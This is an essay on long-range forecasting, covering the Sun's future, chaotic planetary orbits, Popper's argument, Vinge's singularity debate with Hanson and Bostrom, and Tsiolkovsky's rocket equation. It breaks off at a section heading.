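# Whether a strange future can be predicted from theories we already have

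## How a future can be strange and still predictable

A long-range forecast is a claim about something ten or more years ahead, such as climate, weapons, energy prices, future machines or the death of the Sun. Some writers argue that a future can be very unlike the present and still be calculated, because physics, economics and other well-tested theories will still apply. They reject the common complaint that the stranger the world a forecast describes, the less anyone should believe it. Others answer that new knowledge, or minds greater than human ones, will make the future impossible to predict.

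Part of the disagreement comes from confusing strangeness with unpredictability. A future is strange if most people find it absurd when they first hear it described. It is unpredictable if a well-informed person has to spread their probabilities widely over what might happen. Strangeness depends on what people are used to and unpredictability on what they know, so either can occur without the other. The futures-studies magazine FARSIGHT recounts that in 1830 the Swedish navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to supply timber for warships. No admiral would have found a future fleet of wooden ships odd, but by the time the trees were ready in the 1970s, naval shipbuilders had long since switched to iron and steel.

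The Sun's distant future is strange but predictable. In *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, Schröder and Smith (2008) projected it with a computer model of stellar evolution. The Sun's output is rising by about 1% every 110 million years. In roughly a billion years, the extra heat will start to evaporate the oceans. Water vapour traps heat, so the evaporation will cause further warming until the oceans have boiled dry. In 7.59 billion years the Sun will reach its greatest size as a red giant, a swollen and relatively cool star that has used up the hydrogen in its core. Its radius will be 256 times what it is now, or about 1.2 astronomical units (one unit, AU, is the present distance from Earth to the Sun). By a simple scaling, the zone where a planet could hold liquid water will then lie 49 to 71 AU from the Sun, among the icy bodies beyond Neptune.

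Astronomers hardly argue about the outline of this future, even though it is extremely strange. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature on the far future of the universe, treats the Sun's departure from its present stable phase as well established and only the fate of the Earth as controversial. One reason for the confidence is that astronomers have seen other stars in the later stages, which the Sun has yet to reach. Schröder and Smith could check their code against giant stars in binary systems, and they used a formula for mass loss calibrated on old star clusters.

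### The argument and how far it reaches

In general form the argument has three steps:

1. Some theories have passed tests over a range of conditions far wider than daily life.
2. Those theories will go on holding in conditions that nobody has yet met.
3. So people can work out today what the theories imply for those conditions, however odd the result sounds.

Common sense can't rule out a prediction here, because it comes from experience with a narrow range of sizes, speeds, temperatures and prices. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which requires a powerful theory, and the obvious candidates come from physics.

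In *Physics in 100 Years*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2015) uses the name "Core theory" for the quantum theories of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces together with gravity. He includes gravity because he thinks it perverse to leave general relativity out of an inventory of established knowledge. In a magazine version, *Physics in 100 years*, Wilczek (2016) makes the larger claim that these equations provide "secure foundations for chemistry, all plausible forms of engineering" and the description of every astronomical object yet observed. He also quotes Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry and that the trouble lay in solving the equations. Wilczek thinks Dirac's claim looks better than ever.

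Physics is still incomplete, and Wilczek doesn't claim otherwise. Nobody has identified dark matter or explained why empty space has such a small energy density, and the equations break down in the first moments of the Big Bang and deep inside black holes. But engineers are unlikely to build anything that depends on filling these gaps. Wilczek thinks that over the past century, foundational change in physics slowed down while the innovation that physics supports sped up. If he is right, technology can become much stranger without any new laws of physics.

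Wilczek is more confident in forecasts that follow from established theory than in those that go beyond it. In March 2015 he looked forward "with confidence" to the observation of gravitational waves, which general relativity implies, and detectors registered one that September. He only "hazards" predictions about proton decay and a new particle called the axion, both of which need physics beyond the Core theory.

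Page (2020) questions how far the settled part extends. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, a response to a book in which the physicist Sean Carroll uses Wilczek's term "Core theory", Page points out that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether this theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. That is a fair point about what physicists have tested, but the lack of a test is a weak reason to expect a departure from known law.

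### Wells's version, and his frozen Earth

The novelist H. G. Wells made this argument in a January 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, later printed as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913). He observed that geologists had reconstructed the prehuman past from stones and fossils that had always been there. He called this the "inductive past" and proposed that investigators could reconstruct a matching "inductive future" by looking for operating causes instead of fossils.

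Wells conceded that nobody would ever foresee a particular person's life, but he thought crowds were more predictable. He compared them to a cartload of sand, where no one can say where a given grain will end up but anyone can say roughly what shape the heap will have. He acknowledged that the comparison might not hold, because a Napoleon seems to take control of the whole crowd, whereas an unusually heavy grain has no hold over the other grains. If exceptional people matter that much, he said, the most anyone can offer is a conditional prophecy of the form "if people do this, that will follow". Wells himself thought they matter very little, and The Spectator (1902) singled that out as a bold position when it reported the lecture the following week.

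Wells also made a forecast in the lecture that was wrong. After listing several disasters that science could not rule out, he said he was reasonably certain that the Sun would cool until the Earth froze. Physicists now expect the Sun to brighten for billions of years and the oceans to boil. Wells's reasoning was correct for a hot body with no internal supply of energy, but the Sun is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet discovered. Wilczek notes that the energy source of stars was still an embarrassment to physicists more than a decade later.

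This is a difficulty for the second step. The laws of heat that Wells relied on were sound and still are, but he didn't know about a process they did not cover, and the gap was hard to see with the physics of 1902. Modern astronomers can check their predictions against stars they have watched age. A forecaster of something with no existing counterpart has no such check, and has to argue separately that nothing important is missing.

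### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts drawn from a powerful theory differ a good deal in how much else they require.

A limit forecast is a claim about what no future technology or agent will be able to do. Wilczek makes one about physics. The known laws describe how one state of the world turns into the next, so in principle a physicist could use them to calculate forwards or backwards in time indefinitely. Wilczek lists five obstacles to such calculations. Small errors in the starting state can grow enormously. Some regions lie beyond a horizon, so no information from them can reach the observer. A full quantum calculation needs the complete wave function, which nobody can measure. Even with the wave function, quantum theory gives only probabilities for what an observer will see. And the calculation may run into conditions so extreme that the theories become unreliable. He expects the first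 four to look much the same in 100 or 250 years, and this forecast doesn't depend on who will be doing physics then or what machines they will use.

Possibility forecasts are about what someone could build or do. Schröder and Smith describe a scheme by Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams for moving the Earth outwards as the Sun brightens, by steering a body the size of a large asteroid past the Earth every 6,000 years or so. The energy needed is huge by present standards but small compared with what interstellar travel would take. Exploratory engineering searches systematically for such possibilities, using known physical laws to work out what devices we can't yet make could do. Knowing the laws isn't enough, because somebody also has to produce a design and do the calculations. In 2016 Wilczek still listed as an open question whether any material could support a space elevator, a structure reaching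 from the ground into space. The equations that govern the answer are known, but solving them depends on having enough computing power.

A conditional forecast states what follows if some premise comes true, without claiming that it will. According to Schröder and Smith, a planet now orbiting at 1.15 AU would survive the Sun's red-giant peak, and the Earth would need about 8% more angular momentum to reach that orbit. Both results hold whether or not anyone tries to move the Earth.

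The last kind of forecast concerns dates and details. The forecast that the Sun will reach its greatest extent 7.59 billion years from now, give or take 50 million, is unusually good for a forecast of timing. Those about human affairs tend to be much worse. Wells thought that humanity would organise itself into a world state in a couple of hundred years, or perhaps a thousand. A date depends on the laws, the starting conditions, the rate of every step and, where people are involved, their decisions. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about when something will happen and still be right that it is possible.

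### Why a powerful theory is not enough

The motion of the planets ought to be the ideal subject for forecasting. The equations are Newton's with small corrections from relativity, and Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, ranks the problem among the best modelled in physics. He also found that it defeats exact prediction. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical starting positions lead to paths that separate exponentially. Errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years, so an initial error of 15 metres in the position of the Earth becomes

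error after *t* million years ≈ 15 metres × 10^(*t*/10)

After 10 million years the error is 150 metres, and after 50 million it is 1,500 kilometres. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the calculation no longer shows even which side of the Sun the Earth will be on.

Better instruments help very little. By the same formula, measuring the Earth's position ten thousand times more precisely, to 1.5 millimetres, extends the prediction by only 40 million years. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (Batygin and Laughlin, 2008) assumes that errors grow slightly more slowly, by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 million years. At that rate, an initial error of about 10^-42 metres, some 27 powers of ten smaller than an atomic nucleus, grows to 150 metres in 500 million years. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) calls the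 search for one definitive solution valid for all time "quixotic".

The Solar System's future is not strange, since in almost every version the planets go on circling the Sun much as they do now. Much about it can still be predicted as probabilities, even when the planets' exact positions can't be. Laskar and Gastineau computed 2,501 futures of the Solar System over 5 billion years, each from a starting point compatible with current measurements. In about 1% of them Mercury's orbit became very elongated, in many cases enough for Mercury to collide with Venus or the Sun. In one, the disturbance spread to Mars and made a collision between the Earth and Venus possible. The giant planets, by contrast, move very regularly. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior of the Solar System* (2015) reports that the Earth's orbit is highly stable.

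The odds depend on the theory being exactly right. Relativity changes the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns by only 0.43 arcseconds a year, about an eight-thousandth of a degree. When Laskar left relativity out of 1,000 simplified simulations, Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of them.

A distant future can also be easier to predict than a nearer one. FARSIGHT maintains that the Earth's climate 80 million years from now is easier to predict than its climate in 5 million, because the nearer climate depends on greenhouse gases from human activity and the later one on continental drift. The magazine shows no calculation, so this is weak evidence, but it is true that the end of a process can be predictable even when its middle is not.

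### Four questions for any such forecast

A forecast of a strange future depends on whether its theory holds in the new conditions. Observations of other stars show that the theory we use for the Sun does. A forecast can also fail because its theory, though true, leaves out the process that matters, as happened with Wells's frozen Earth.

A prediction depends on how well its inputs are known, and the disagreement over the Earth's fate is almost entirely about inputs. As the Sun loses about a third of its mass, its gravity weakens and the Earth's orbit should widen to about 1.5 AU, clear of the Sun's surface. But the Earth also raises a tidal bulge on the giant Sun, and the drag from that bulge pulls the Earth inward. Schröder and Smith conclude that the Earth will be inside the Sun some 500,000 years before the Sun reaches its peak size. They use a tidal friction coefficient of 0.038, which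 observations of binary stars support to within a factor of two; the Earth would escape if the coefficient were below 0.013. *Population synthesis of exoplanets accounting for orbital variations due to stellar evolution* (2023) predicts that the Earth will survive at 1.92 AU. Its model omits tides, but the paper reports that the Sun in its model stays small enough to spare the Earth even with them. It also acknowledges that Schröder and Smith use a more realistic figure for the Sun's chemical make-up, which favors their conclusion.

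Small errors grow in predictions of the planets' positions but stay small in predictions of the Sun's size. When Schröder and Smith varied the rate of mass loss across its plausible range, the Sun's peak radius stayed between 249 and 256 times its present radius.

People who believe a forecast and dislike it have a reason to make it false. This could happen even with a forecast about the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that deliberate intervention on the Sun could let the Earth narrowly avoid being swallowed. The problem is much greater for forecasts about next century's weapons or fuels. Wells held that the future was as open to inference as the past only "until man comes in". He thought the question of what would come after man was the most insoluble in the world, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later claimed that the arrival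 of greater minds makes the future unknowable.

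## Whether new knowledge or greater minds put the future out of reach

Wells thought human beings in general made the future hard to infer, while the philosopher Karl Popper blamed the growth of human knowledge in particular. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict where society is heading. His main target was Marxism.

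### Popper's argument

The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept the first premise. The second needs more support. He was already convinced that nobody can anticipate today what people will only know tomorrow, but he also had a logical proof. Suppose some scientists try on Monday to work out what they will discover on Friday. If they succeed on Monday, they have already made the discovery, so it can't be made on Friday. If the calculation takes them until Friday, they haven't predicted anything.

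Popper held that the same goes for a calculating machine and for a whole society of scientists, because each would be trying to predict its own results. The proof doesn't apply to an outsider who already knows more. A teacher can often predict what her pupils will find out next week, but nobody already knows what humanity as a whole has yet to discover.

Popper claimed that nobody can predict historical developments, but only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He said explicitly that he had not refuted every kind of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. So he allowed conditional forecasts about society and rejected unconditional ones, though how strongly his argument counts against an unconditional forecast depends on how much new knowledge would affect the outcome.

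New knowledge can spoil a forecast by showing that it was wrong or by changing the thing being forecast, and Popper was concerned only with the second. The discovery of nuclear fusion overturned Wells's forecast of a frozen Earth without changing the Sun. The Swedish navy's oaks are a better example of Popper's problem, because people learned to build better ships out of iron and steel, and this changed what the navy had tried to forecast.

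The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. A forecast becomes a prophecy when its truth depends on knowledge people have yet to create. One of his examples is a warning from around 1970 that colour television could not last because its screens needed the rare metal europium to produce red, and the known reserves would run out. The figures may well have been right, but engineers later developed screens that didn't need europium.

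Deutsch applies the distinction even to astronomy. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argued that the Sun's distant future depends on what intelligent life decides to do about it, and therefore on politics and economics as well as nuclear physics. If he is right, the standard forecast that the Sun will become a red giant assumes that nobody interferes, which seems to be the correct way to read it. The forecast is still very informative, because interfering with a star would take enormous effort.

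### Discoveries and limits

Popper's proof is about predicting the content of discoveries. A forecaster who has no idea what engineers will invent can still know that no invention of theirs will do certain things.

Heat engines are a good example. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists knew that an engine working between a hot source and cooler surroundings can turn at most this fraction of its heat into work:

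maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

If a heat engine's source is at 900 kelvin and its surroundings are at 300, its efficiency can be at most 1 − 300/900, or about 67%. The temperatures must be in kelvin, which count up from absolute zero. Inventors had already proposed gas turbines by 1850, but nobody then could have described a modern one in working detail because, by Popper's argument, a full description would have amounted to inventing it. The limit still applies to the modern turbine, and no heat engine has ever exceeded it.

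Limit forecasts are compatible with Popper's argument, and he more or less recommends them. Elsewhere in the same book he points out that every law of nature can take the form of a prohibition, such as "you can't build a perpetual motion machine", and he suggests that social scientists look for similar prohibitions.

The laws behind the limits are theories too, and someone may refute them, as Popper thought could happen to any scientific theory. But when physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, Newton's equations still worked almost perfectly in the conditions where people had tested them. A new theory is far more likely to move a limit in conditions that nobody has explored than to allow a steam engine that runs without fuel. The europium forecast failed for a different reason. The forecaster treated a limit on one way of making a television screen as a limit on television.

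Forecasts of what is possible escape the argument for another reason. If somebody works out today, from known laws and in enough detail, that a certain machine would function, nobody has to anticipate that knowledge because it already exists. Popper's proof does rule out the further claim that nothing better will come along. So a forecaster can sometimes set a lower limit on future abilities, based on what a known design could do, and an upper limit, based on what the laws forbid. New knowledge will determine what happens between these limits, which can be very far apart.

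Even some growth of knowledge is predictable in outline. A company that starts a five-year drug trial can expect to learn in five years whether the drug works. Wilczek's forecast about gravitational waves was of this kind. In such cases, people can foresee which question someone will answer, and sometimes make a good guess at the answer.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Popper assumed that the people making the discoveries would be much like us. Vernor Vinge dropped that assumption and considered the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours, which he called the "singularity". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes how this prospect led writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to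 something unknowable that would arrive soon.

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a passage in which Vinge calls the coming change "essentially unknowable" and uses an analogy to explain why it would differ from earlier technical change. Someone could bring Mark Twain to the present in a time machine and explain the modern world to him fairly quickly, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and after the singularity we would be in the goldfish's position.

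Taken literally, this claim is much stronger than Popper's. Popper allowed conditional predictions, but if future minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond fish, we may not even be able to state the right conditions.

The claim got its most careful examination in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson set up an exchange about Vinge's version alone. He thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to criticise it properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

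The philosopher Nick Bostrom began his contribution by separating three claims that people had conflated. "Superintelligence" is the claim that minds much greater than human ones will appear, "Verticality" that technological change will become extremely fast, and "Unpredictability" that we can't know what comes afterwards. Bostrom pointed out that the first two could be true and the third false. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because doing so tended to create a "mental block".

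Bostrom (1997) had made a related objection the year before in *Re: Black Goo*, an email to the same circle. He argued that if the singularity is the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it happens depends on the observer. Even if change sped up immensely and computing power exploded, there would be no singularity for a person who had found one meaningful thing to predict about it.

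Bostrom also noted that Unpredictability is a claim about what anyone could ever know, which is much stronger than the claim that people know little now. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, because they couldn't connect anything they did now with any result. That is a good reason to want the claim to be false but not evidence that it is, so Bostrom needed examples of things one could predict.

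### Bostrom's examples

Bostrom's boldest prediction in *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997) was that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the upper limit on that speed, since nothing known can travel faster than light, but the prediction also assumes a motive to colonise. Bostrom argued that a civilisation that prospers for a few hundred years beyond our present level will probably learn to build self-replicating probes, that these will make colonisation cheap, and that there is "a significant probability" that the civilisation will choose to use them.

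Unlike most forecasts about greater minds, this one can be partly checked, because other civilisations might have reached that stage before us. At a tenth of the speed of light, a wave would cross the Milky Way in roughly a million years, a short time for a galaxy more than ten billion years old. Bostrom cites an estimate of about 10 billion habitable planets in the galaxy, yet nobody has noticed a wave. Perhaps civilisations like ours hardly ever arise, or they tend to destroy themselves, or Bostrom was wrong about what they do next. The lack of a visible wave doesn't show which explanation is right, but it should make people less confident about the motive.

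His next example was economic. If several independent agents compete after the singularity, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality, however strange they are otherwise. Hanson later wrote a book applying this principle to an economy of emulated brains. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents, in which case the forecast wouldn't apply.

The most determined sceptic on this point was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his work on the dangers of AI. In 1998 he argued that people who imagine life after the singularity rely on assumptions from evolution, everyday physics and the games mortals play with one another, and that none of these assumptions would still hold. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent. These are fair questions for an economist, because economics can predict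 very little without scarcity or conflict. But Yudkowsky was making forecasts too. He expected the Earth and the Sun to end up as computing elements, which is an inference from physics and from a guess about what minds after the singularity would want.

Bostrom's last example was about values. People will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence what it wants, and advanced technology will let it reshape the world to match. Each plausible set of values therefore defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the superintelligence is built and predict that the world will settle into one of the matching attractors.

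Bostrom admitted that this might tell us less than it seems to. Even if we knew that the universe would be arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out what physical structure that requires, or to imagine living in it. A bigger problem is that the list stays short only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom said that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the machine could end up with almost any goal, and forecasters could no longer narrow the possibilities to a short list.

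### The goldfish

Hanson criticized the analogy for treating intelligence as a ladder on which each creature is baffled by anything a few rungs up. He argued that the more important difference is between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract comprehension at all. Humans have it, along with general language and some developed sciences of mind, so he saw little reason to think that a more capable mind's workings could never be explained to us. Individuals can only cope with so much complexity, but groups of people already run systems that no single member understands. Hanson thought our view of the future would fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it usually does, rather than stop at a wall.

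Deutsch's later work supports Hanson here. He holds that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine could think faster or remember more than we do, but it couldn't have ideas that we could never understand.

I think this answers the goldfish argument, but it doesn't give us much foresight. Understanding an explanation once someone offers it is very different from producing it beforehand. Twain could have understood a mobile phone, but he didn't predict one. Deutsch thinks people can understand anything but can't prophesy, and he sees no conflict between the two. So even if the goldfish argument fails completely, that doesn't affect Popper's argument. Faster minds may also add to the problem by creating new knowledge much faster.

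Hal Finney, a programmer, reversed the analogy and asked how well small animals predict us. In an email discussion that September (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he suggested judging an insect's model of humans only on the things the model is about. A butterfly has no idea what people are thinking, but it flies away from large animals, some of which would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive by living with us. By that standard, even an insect successfully predicts a few aspects of human behaviour. We might likewise predict simple things about far greater minds without coming close to understanding them.

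The argument is clever, but its examples make insects look more capable than they are. Fleas and lice adapted to their hosts over a very long time, as the ones that got it wrong died, whereas we would be facing the new minds for the first time. Insects also had no defence against insecticides, a product of human thought well outside what their instincts cover.

### What no mind can do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, defined prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others, which doesn't require certainty. Nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, for example, but people had good grounds for thinking it very likely. By that definition, anyone who can rule out some futures has predicted something, and Nielsen thought physics and computer science were the best places to look for ways to do so.

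One of his examples was a result from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The short proof starts with a particle that has two basic states, called 0 and 1. The particle can also be in a combination of them, *a*·0 + *b*·1, where the numbers *a* and *b* determine the chance of finding each. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a machine given this combination produces the same combination of the results it would produce from 0 and 1 separately.

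Suppose a machine copies the basic states correctly, so that it turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Linearity then settles what it must do with the combination:

*a*·0 + *b*·1 → *a*·00 + *b*·11

But two true copies of the combination would be

(*a*·0 + *b*·1)(*a*·0 + *b*·1) = *a*²·00 + *ab*·01 + *ab*·10 + *b*²·11

The terms 01 and 10 appear only in the second expression, so the two expressions can match only if *a* or *b* is zero, in which case the original state was not a combination. A machine that copies the basic states therefore cannot copy any combination of them.

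Physicists had everything this proof needs by the 1920s, but more than fifty years passed before anyone noticed that their theory forbids copying. Nielsen concluded that people who already have the right laws may still have much to learn about what those laws rule out. The discovery also complicates Popper's view that the growth of knowledge makes history harder to predict. It often does, but this discovery, which nobody had foreseen, made the future easier to predict because it ruled out a whole class of machines.

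Computer scientists have found similar limits. Nielsen mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous logical circuit from a compressed description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve it efficiently. A machine could eventually get the answer, but even modest cases would take far more time and memory than it could ever have. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the proof applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

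Limits of this kind are the strongest reply to Vinge, since they hold no matter what kinds of minds come to exist. But they are rather remote from what most people want to know. Nielsen conceded that he wasn't sure one could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and he observed that forecasters do badly at this even within our own society.

### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

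In his replies, Vinge conceded much and reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in a general way. He agreed with Nielsen that some clear goals are unattainable, although he or one of his characters had once suggested that any goal humans could state and measure would be attainable after the singularity.

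He had also come to find a more familiar kind of superhuman plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman's mind might be similar, with vast hidden processing feeding a conscious part not much deeper than a person's. From outside, it would seem like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

Still, Vinge's intuition continued to favour the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He also kept the word "singularity" when others suggested "horizon". A horizon moves with the traveller, who remains the same person, but Vinge told Finney and colleagues that he expected something more like the change from a four-cell embryo to a child. He didn't think that calling the child merely an enhanced embryo would describe what had happened.

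Hanson answered "O.K. Uncle", but complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. That is a little harsh, because "qualitatively less understandable" partly describes what the changes would be like. But Hanson was right that the claim had become much milder. A future that is only less understandable is not completely beyond prediction, and the two men now disagreed mostly about how soon the change would come and how fast it would go.

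Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree and varies from one aspect of the future to another. A forecaster who can exclude a single scenario, or only show that certain probabilities are less reasonable than others, has some predictive power. Bostrom was arguing partly against Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had called predictability irrelevant to preparing for the future and recommended learning from experience and building resilient institutions. He replied that these policies also rely on prediction, because experience is useful only if its lessons will apply in the future, and judging which institutions will be resilient requires a forecast.

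Bostrom also gives an everyday example of a later time being easier to predict than an earlier one. One hour into a journey, a traveller could be almost anywhere along the way, but after five hours she will very probably be at her destination. Her later location is easier to predict because she wants to get somewhere and is good at getting there.

### Predicting the winner and not the moves

The same reasoning applies to a mind greater than the forecaster's. A weak chess player who faces a world champion can be very confident that she will lose, even though she can't predict the champion's moves. If she could predict them, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. Popper's proof has the same form, because predicting a discovery means making it.

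Yudkowsky, whose position had changed considerably since 1998, named this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable than its observer, the observer becomes less sure of its particular actions but, if they know its goal, more sure of the result.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

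*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and *E* = 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 99 points. Nothing in the formula refers to openings, tactics or any particular move.

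The forecast of the result is more than a summary of many vague forecasts about moves. Suppose that before each of the champion's moves a spectator writes down a probability for every legal option, and that over many games her probabilities turn out to be well calibrated. Suppose a machine then replaces the champion and picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Her probabilities describe the machine's moves perfectly, but sooner or later it will play one of the blunders to which she gave a small chance, and it will lose to opponents whom the champion would beat. The spectator's belief that the champion is strong contains information about how the moves fit together that is missing from her move-by-move probabilities.

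The chess analogy is weaker outside the game because everybody knows that both players want checkmate, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want. A forecaster can therefore predict only that it will tend to get what it wants. To predict what the world would be like, the forecaster has to go back to something like Bostrom's list of values, with all its difficulties.

The rules of chess are also fixed and complete, so a champion can surprise an opponent only with moves that both players already know are legal. In the real world, a more capable agent might exploit processes that we have never noticed, much as the Sun was burning a fuel that Wells had never heard of. The formula also depends on ratings from thousands of past games. We have no comparable record of contests between humans and vastly greater minds over the future as a whole, so nobody can say what *d* would be.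 If there were several such minds of roughly equal strength, even knowing their *d* over humans wouldn't let us predict which of them would win.

We can make some predictions about a chess game without knowing the players' ratings or guessing their motives. A player with only a king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king, because no position exists in which those pieces give mate. This is true of beginners, champions and any machine anyone ever builds, as long as they are playing chess.

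## Spaceflight and the rocket equation

In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1903), a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, calculated how people could leave the Earth. He began by ruling out balloons and guns. Balloons can't rise above the air that holds them up. A gun as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in principle throw a shell 300 km high, but everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times more than usual while it was in the barrel. No passenger and hardly any instrument would survive that. A rocket avoids this problem because it can build up its speed gradually.

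In 1903, nobody had flown a liquid-fuel rocket, and the first satellite was 54 years away. Tsiolkovsky predicted that spaceflight was possible but gave no date, and he conceded that a solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done.

### The equation

A rocket moves forwards by throwing gas backwards. When it ejects a small mass *dm* at a speed *v* relative to itself, the rest of the rocket, of mass *m*, must gain an equal and opposite momentum, so its speed rises by *v* × *dm*/*m*. Adding up these small gains until the tanks are empty gives

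change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

The change in speed is what the rocket would gain with no gravity or air to slow it. The exhaust speed is how fast the gas leaves the nozzle, and it depends mostly on the fuel. The starting mass includes all the propellant, meaning the fuel and the oxygen to burn it. The final mass is everything left when the propellant is gone, including engines, empty tanks and cargo. The mass ratio is the starting mass divided by the final mass.

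Spaceflight is difficult mainly because the natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly. A rocket needs a mass ratio of about 2.7 to reach its own exhaust speed, 7.4 to reach twice that speed, and 20 to reach three times that speed.

Tsiolkovsky calculated an exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s by assuming that all the heat from burning hydrogen and oxygen would go into the motion of the gas. If the propellant weighs three times as much as the rest of the rocket, the mass ratio is 4 and the final speed is 5.7 × ln 4, or 7.9 km/s, which is nearly enough to circle the Earth. If the propellant weighs six times as much as the rest, the final speed is 11.1 km/s, which is nearly enough to leave the Earth for good.

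He was less successful when he went beyond the chemistry of his day. He suggested that chemists might split the known elements into lighter ones that would release "incomparably" more energy when they combined. But hydrogen is the lightest element, and rocket engineers still use it as fuel.

### Reaching orbit

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. On the way up, the rocket also has to fight gravity and push through the air, so in practice it needs about 9.4 km/s. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio:

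starting mass / final mass = *e*^(change in speed / exhaust speed)

With an exhaust speed of 3.3 km/s, typical of a good engine burning kerosene, the mass ratio is *e*^(9.4/3.3), or about 17. Hydrogen engines manage about 4.4 km/s, which lowers it to about 8.5. Tsiolkovsky assumed 5.7 km/s, which would have given a ratio of only 5.2, so he was too optimistic about the fuel. His conclusion still holds, but only because engineers found a way to handle the higher ratios.

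A ratio of 17 means that 94% of the rocket's mass at launch is propellant, leaving 6% for everything else. Suppose tanks and engines make up a tenth of a loaded rocket's mass, not counting cargo. A 100-tonne rocket would then need more than 10 tonnes of tanks and engines for its 94 tonnes of propellant. It has room for less than 6, so it can't reach orbit even without cargo.

The solution is to put a small rocket on top of a large one and drop the large one when its tanks are empty. The small rocket starts with the speed it has already been given and no longer has to carry the dead weight. With the same fuel and the same tanks, two stages that each supply half of the 9.4 km/s work out like this:

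| | Lower stage | Upper stage |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass at ignition | 100 tonnes | 15.6 tonnes |
| Propellant burned | 75.9 tonnes | 11.9 tonnes |
| Empty tanks and engines | 8.4 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes |
| Mass left to carry on | 15.6 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| Speed gained | 4.7 km/s | 4.7 km/s |

Each stage needs a mass ratio of only about 4.2, and 2.4 tonnes of cargo reach orbit. These figures are close to those of real rockets. In *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the astronaut Don Pettit writes that a rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% useful payload.

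Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculations were for a single rocket. The American physicist Robert Goddard patented a multistage design in 1914, and in *Liquid-propellant Rocket Development* (Goddard, 1936) he described it as a series of rockets of decreasing size, each fired when the one below is empty. So engineers could be confident about orbital flight long before any factory could build the vehicle. Eric Drexler later used this as his model of exploratory engineering, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*.

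### Three people who said it couldn't be done

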